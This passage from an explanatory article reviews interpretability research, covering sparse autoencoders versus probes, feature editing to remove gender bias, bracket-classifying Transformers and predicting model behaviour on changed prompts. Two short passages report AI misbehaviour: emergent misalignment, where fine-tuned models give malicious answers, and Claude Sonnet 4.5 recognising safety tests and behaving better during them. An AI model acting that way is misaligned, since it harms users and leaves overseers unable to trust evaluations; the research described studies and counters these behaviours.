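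An autoencoder is nonlinear, but it calculates the strengths in one quick step that it learned from the combinations in its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared this with a slower method that runs a new search on each input for a few dictionary directions that add up to the activations. In one setup, the training data paired concept 1 with 2 and concept 2 with 3, and the test paired 1 with 3. In simulations, the search recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary. It did not close the gap when it used the autoencoder's dictionary, so the main fault was in the directions the autoencoder had learned.

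Their argument implies that linear probes should also fail on some new combinations. Smith and colleagues' linear probe did not fail, so the problem may be less common in practice, or their test may have lacked the combinations that cause it. On activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B, the search with a learned dictionary beat one common type of autoencoder on all eight datasets tested.

Lim and colleagues traced such drift to directions missing from the dictionary. They proved that the mismatch is at most proportional to the change in the activations' average squares and products. In one example, GPT-2 predicted the word "American". With the original dictionary, the three most important features favoured unrelated words over nationalities, with a total score of −0.55. After realignment the score was +1.39, which made much more sense for that prediction.

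Realignment would not have improved the detector of harmful requests, because it leaves every strength fᵢ(x) unchanged and a probe on readable features uses only the strengths. It also would not have helped the "living room" feature, which needed to activate on different text.

### What readers disputed

In the comments on the DeepMind post, Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that the test showed little about autoencoders. Even if they split activations perfectly into readable concepts, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiment tested the broader idea that classifiers transfer better when they depend on few concepts, and that the arguments for this idea had always been fairly weak.

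A team member replied that this experiment was only one reason for their change of direction. Autoencoders had also done poorly at other tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model. They added that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so a large gap counts against autoencoders whether the autoencoders missed the concept or the model never represented it as a single concept.

Another reader pointed out that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. A feature that captured the model's concept would then score worse on the labels but be more useful for understanding the model. This reader suggested using features to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. Smith and colleagues instead measured accuracy against the labels, which counted a harmful request as harmful whether or not the model complied.

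Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding to decide which features a classifier may use. His group had already tried this.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so a classifier that used only gender would get 50% of the professions right.

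Their procedure, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each feature contributes to the classifier's performance. If m(x) is the classifier's error on a biography, the effect of feature i is

m(x with fᵢ set to 0) − m(x).

This picked out 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including features that promoted words associated with women. They set these to zero and, in one version, retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

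| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had used no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. The edit resembles setting the asthma term to zero in the pneumonia model, but here the researchers could use balanced test data to confirm that it worked.

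This procedure depended on features that people could read. Marks and colleagues wanted to repeat it with individual neurons but gave up, because almost none were interpretable and they could not tell which to remove. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons, the classifier got only 75.5% of the professions right. In the experiments with object outlines and rewritten reviews, by contrast, people could supply their knowledge without understanding anything inside the network.

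The task was easier than it first seemed, though. Later work found that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. This made Marks less confident that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but he still thought it could matter where people know about a misleading cue and cannot collect data that separate it from the right one. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretation.

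*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the profession task with a faster way of finding the relevant features. The method matched SHIFT's accuracy, and sometimes slightly exceeded it, while using fewer features. This is useful confirmation, but it comes from the same task, where the misleading cue is mostly single words.

### Blocking features during fine-tuning

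Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers had already found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the same effect under several other kinds of training.

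*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to reduce emergent misalignment by identifying a small set of internal features that control the unwanted behaviour, then discouraging the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six fine-tuning domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the intended task.

When fine-tuning continued for long enough, the protection weakened and the misalignment came back. This apparently happened because the model began to use other features or layers, much as the pneumonia model could use wheezing in place of asthma. An edit that works at first may therefore need checking after any further training.

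SHIFT and BLOCK-EM intervene on features that someone has identified as a problem, while the probes for harmful requests used whichever features best fit the training data. This difference may explain why the results look so much better, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

### The team's view since 2025

After the March 2025 results, the DeepMind team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had "become a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

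Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's broader position in late 2025, and Nanda also presented it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team wrote that its prediction about readable classifiers "by and large seems to have been false". It now considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a model's hidden goal. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose instead.

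In one of its examples, Anthropic researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests and behaving better during them. They compared one pair of prompts to find a single direction in the model's activations, and partly succeeded by subtracting it. Features from autoencoders did no better.

Other groups have continued to develop autoencoders. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses them to detect small changes in prompts that lower a model's performance. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) reported a new design that beat earlier autoencoders on one standard set of probing tasks, but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

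## Predicting how a Transformer treats inputs it has not seen

One reader of the DeepMind post suggested using internal features to predict what a model will do. Li and colleagues proposed a similar test for interpretations in general. Researchers who understand a model should be able to study it on familiar inputs and predict how it will treat unfamiliar ones. Interpretability researchers more often test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether the output changes as expected. This may reveal little about how the network treats new inputs. Li and colleagues compare their aim to the tolerances of a well-understood instrument, from which users know under what conditions it may fail.

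This standard comes close to treating transferability as the ability to predict how a Transformer will handle new inputs. Either a person or a program that reads the network's internals can make the prediction.

### Two rules that fit the same bracket strings

Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point, as in the bracket languages that Friedman and colleagues used to test simplified copies. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j, a string of n brackets is valid when

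o(n) = c(n) under the counting rule, and

o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j under the nesting rule.

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules, such as `( ( ) )`, and half satisfy neither, such as `( ) ) )`. The string `( ) ) (` satisfies only one of the rules, unlike any string in training.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
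| Closed so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The counting rule accepts this string because it has two brackets of each kind. The nesting rule rejects it because two brackets have closed by position 3 and only one has opened. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation. They tested the models on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A model that counts accepts all of them, and one that follows the nesting rule rejects all of them.

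All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their results on new strings varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every new string and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, though only three rejected them all. The models differed in their number of layers and attention heads, in weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small) and in their random starting weights. Models with one layer never learned the nesting rule.

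Eighteen of the one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, which ordinary test scores had not revealed. This method would have failed on many familiar strings, so the models must have used a different one there. Li and colleagues suspect that the bracket method was left over from early in training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

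### Attention heads that track violations

The models classify a string at a marker placed after its last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how each attention head distributes its attention from that marker. A head tracks violations in a string if some threshold separates the attention it gives to violations from the attention it gives to the other brackets. In `( ) ) )`, positions 3 and 4 are violations. A head that gives the four brackets 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4 of its attention tracks them, and so does a head that gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.05. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations in at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

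Almost all of these heads belonged to two types.

- Violation-detecting heads attend to the violations.
- Sign-matching heads attend to violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other brackets if it is not. In `( ) ) )` they attend to the two violations. In `) ( ( (`, where only the first bracket is a violation, they attend to the other three.

A model that only counts brackets does not need to locate violations, so a hierarchical head suggests that the model has learned to check nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those that had such a head on familiar strings rejected more than half of the new strings. Only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had such a head. Earlier work had shown that a Transformer can check nesting with nearly uniform attention, which may explain how the others managed without one.

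Li and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of information predict which rule a held-out model will follow. The table gives the AUC for telling nesting models from the others.

| Information used | Random models held out | All models with one depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
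| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already trained similar models would therefore have predicted better from the training settings than from the attention patterns. The attention patterns became useful when the settings were new, because predictions from the settings alone were then little better than guessing.

The five statistics are general measures, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the string, and don't refer to violations. A program combined them into a prediction. They still worked slightly better than the hierarchical heads, so a prediction can succeed without an explanation that people can follow.

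### Models that turn statements into questions

The second experiment used 79 language models, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", a model should move "does" to the front. It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and in the training sentences these were always the same word. The two auxiliaries differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first one gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

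Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model produced the question. A head qualified if it put more than 20% of its attention there in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 of the 79 models. Of these 59, 76% preferred the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of all the models that preferred this rule had such a head.

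These percentages imply that 53 of the 79 models preferred the main-clause rule, so assuming that every model uses that rule gives the right answer for 53. Predicting the rule from the head gives the right answer for 57. The head does help predict the rule, but less than the percentages suggest. However, all 79 models had the same architecture and training settings, so these could not have predicted the differences between the models.

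### Removing the attention patterns

The heads might predict that a model follows the nesting rule without helping it do so. To test this, Li and colleagues forced every head in the bracket models to spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected if those heads help with nesting. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so these heads predicted the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. The researchers found the same pattern when they altered one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with that head's average attention.

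This result depends on how Li and colleagues classified the heads. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. The interference appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead used behaviour on familiar strings, which is the only information available for a prediction, removing the attention patterns tended to weaken nesting for both types of head. The signal used to predict the rule therefore conflicts less with the causal evidence than the main result suggests.

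In the language models, altering the heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary changed the average preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point. These heads also predicted the rule, but the test found no sign that they helped or hindered it.

The effects of removing attention patterns also depended on the data. In the bracket models, removing them lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new strings. The correlation between the two effects across models was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a network may have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere. Another possible reason is that a model only needs to count brackets on familiar strings. Attention spread evenly over a string still gives the final marker an average of all the brackets, which is enough to tell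 whether half of them are opening ones.

In either case, researchers who removed an attention head and saw no change on familiar data could easily and wrongly conclude that it would not matter on new data either. Simplified copies of a network can mislead people in the same way.

Li and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers without working out the mechanism. Their view is instrumentalist: a scientific concept is justified if it helps predict observations, whether or not it describes the real mechanism. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to rely on a model but riskier for someone trying to repair one. An engineer who strengthened the sign-matching heads because they accompany nesting might make the model worse at nesting.

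### Counterfactual simulation

Causal evidence was more useful in a study of a larger model. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after changes to its prompts, such as typing errors or a different language. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model reached its answer by the steps it normally uses to reach correct answers.

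The method requires a hypothesis about the steps the model takes to reach an answer. To name the country a city is in, for example, the model might first represent the country internally and then output its name. Huang and colleagues would test an answer to a new prompt as follows.

1. They find where the model represents the country. They take pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, copy part of the activations from one into the other, and search for the part that makes the second answer change to match the first.
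2. They give the model the new prompt, which might ask about Lyon, and record its answer, "France", along with the activations that represent the country.
3. They copy those activations into a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly, such as one about Kyoto, and leave the rest of that prompt's activations unchanged.
4. They check whether the model now answers "France" instead of "Japan".
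5. They repeat the last two steps with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of prompts for which the copied activations produce the expected answer.

Let r_familiar and r_new be the activations for the two prompts, and let the rows of Q be the directions that represent the country. The copying step replaces r_familiar with

r_familiar − QᵀQ r_familiar + QᵀQ r_new.

If the activations were two numbers and the first represented the country, copying that number from (7, 1) into (3, 4) would give (7, 4).

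If the model answers "France" in nine out of ten familiar prompts, the score is 0.9, and the original answer is probably correct. A low score suggests that the answer came from something else in the new prompt. The method requires neither the right answer nor examples of the model's mistakes.

However, the method should have trouble with mistakes the model makes consistently. Suppose the model represents Almaty as a Russian city. Copying those activations into other prompts would produce "Russia" every time, so the wrong answer would get a high score. The method works best when most errors happen because the model departs from its usual steps.

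### Results on changed prompts

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks with two changes to each. Half of the answers in every test set were wrong. The table gives the AUC for one change per task. It compares counterfactual simulation with the model's confidence in the first words of its answer and with two probes. One probe used activations from the end of the prompt. The other used the activations that the researchers had identified as causes of the answer.

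| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, end of prompt | Probe, causal activations | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? (different currency symbol) | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Which name appears only once? (Chinese names) | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? (both examples from Suriname) | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
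| Multiple-choice exam (misleading extra option) | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Avoid identifying a Harry Potter passage (rephrased question) | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation scored best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Part of this advantage may come from running the model many times for each answer.

The two probes give a fairer comparison of causal and other features, since they differ only in the activations they use. The causal activations were better in the first three tasks. In the last two, they were at the end of the prompt, so the probes had nearly the same information. But when the researchers rephrased the question about names, a probe on the causal activations scored 0.665, lower than the 0.749 for a probe on activations outside the causal part.

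Confidence became much less informative when the model made more mistakes. In one series of tests, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time and confidence had an AUC of 0.903. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.93 in both cases.

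The method requires knowing how the model does the task. For the exam, which covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects a multiple-choice option. Simulation was slightly worse than confidence on familiar exam questions and only slightly better after the change.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies appear to disagree about whether a feature must have a causal role to be a good predictor of how a model treats new inputs. Huang and colleagues write that only features a model uses to make its predictions "can reliably signal model behavior", but Li and colleagues predicted a rule from attention heads that did not support it.

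The sign-matching heads are weaker evidence against Huang and colleagues than they seem. Removing them changed the output, so they had a causal role, though it was the opposite of what their presence suggested. The heads in the question-forming models are a better counterexample because they predicted the rule but had no measurable effect on it. But their predictions were only moderately accurate, so someone could still argue that a signal needs a causal role to be reliable.

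The two groups also predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many separately trained models to predict which rule each one follows. A head can be useful for this if it tends to develop in models that learn the rule, even if it contributes nothing to following it. Huang and colleagues compared answers from a single model. Its heads are the same for every prompt, so their presence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Whether the model followed its usual steps is a natural choice of predictor because it varies with the prompt.

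Their changes to the prompts also did not change the correct way to do each task. The new bracket strings instead expose an ambiguity in the training data. Given `( ) ) (`, a counting model follows its usual steps and accepts the string. Counterfactual simulation might well rate this answer as reliable. Those steps gave the right answer on every familiar string, but they are wrong for anyone who wants the model to check nesting.

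Li and colleagues' results still raise a problem for Huang and colleagues' method, which identifies causal features on familiar data and assumes that they play the same role on other data. In the bracket models, the effects of an intervention on familiar data did not reliably predict its effects on new data. The assumption seems to have held well enough for most of the changes to Llama's prompts, but it may not hold under larger shifts.

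### Predictions that can fail

Lee and colleagues regard prediction as the strongest form of evaluation, because a mistaken interpretation can fail a test that nobody has run before. Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" must be masculine or feminine. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might represent doctors or men, and no training sentence could distinguish the two.

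The two interpretations lead to different predictions about a sentence that describes a female doctor. If the neuron represents doctors, it should be active and push the model towards the masculine form. If it represents men, it should be inactive. Only the first result would be evidence of bias. Researchers can use the interpretations to design this test before anyone notices a mistranslation, just as they can use the two bracket rules to choose which strings to test.

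Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none met all three standards. They rated sparse autoencoders and probes as possibly predictive, but thought autoencoder features were not reproducible, partly because the features depend on the training data. They rated concept bottleneck models as not predictive, and attention as failing all three standards.

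These ratings are judgments, and the low one for attention is too sweeping if it covers every use of attention patterns, because how researchers use a method can matter more than which family it belongs to. Li and colleagues made a falsifiable claim about attention patterns and tested it on held-out models. The low rating is fair for an attention map shown without any claim about new inputs.

### From brackets to olympiad problems

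Small synthetic tasks make these tests possible because researchers know which rules fit the data and can write inputs on which those rules give different answers. They can also train hundreds of models and see which internal patterns accompany which behaviour. A developer of a large language model usually has one finished model and no list of the rules it might have learned. Li and colleagues note that any one attention head tends to matter less in a larger network, so a simple pattern like the one they found may be harder to find.

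Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, make a similar complaint about existing interpretability benchmarks, which mostly use simple or artificial tasks. Their competition at NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, is based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems solve difficult mathematics problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem's wording or content, and must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions.

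The organisers planned to use 180 problems, with 30 kept secret for the final test. For many of the problems, mathematicians wrote a short program that computes the answer from the numbers in the problem. For example, a geometry problem asks for the length of a segment in a triangle, and the program can calculate the new answer when the triangle's sides change. Other changes rename the variables, add irrelevant information or introduce typing errors. Some remove a necessary premise, so the right response is to recognise that the problem has no solution.

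Štefánik and colleagues found large drops in accuracy on selected problems. Rephrasing one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These examples show that such changes can disrupt capable models, but not how often.

The organisers tested two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model. A probe on its activations predicted robustness with 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on its uncertainty during reasoning reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may have learned very little. The organisers planned to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026 but do not seem to have met that date.

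An entrant could score well in the competition without understanding the model. The rules let entrants use a model's weights and activations, but also its output probabilities and other statistics that can be computed without examining its internals. To show that interpretation helps, an entry would have to beat the best method that uses only the model's outputs.
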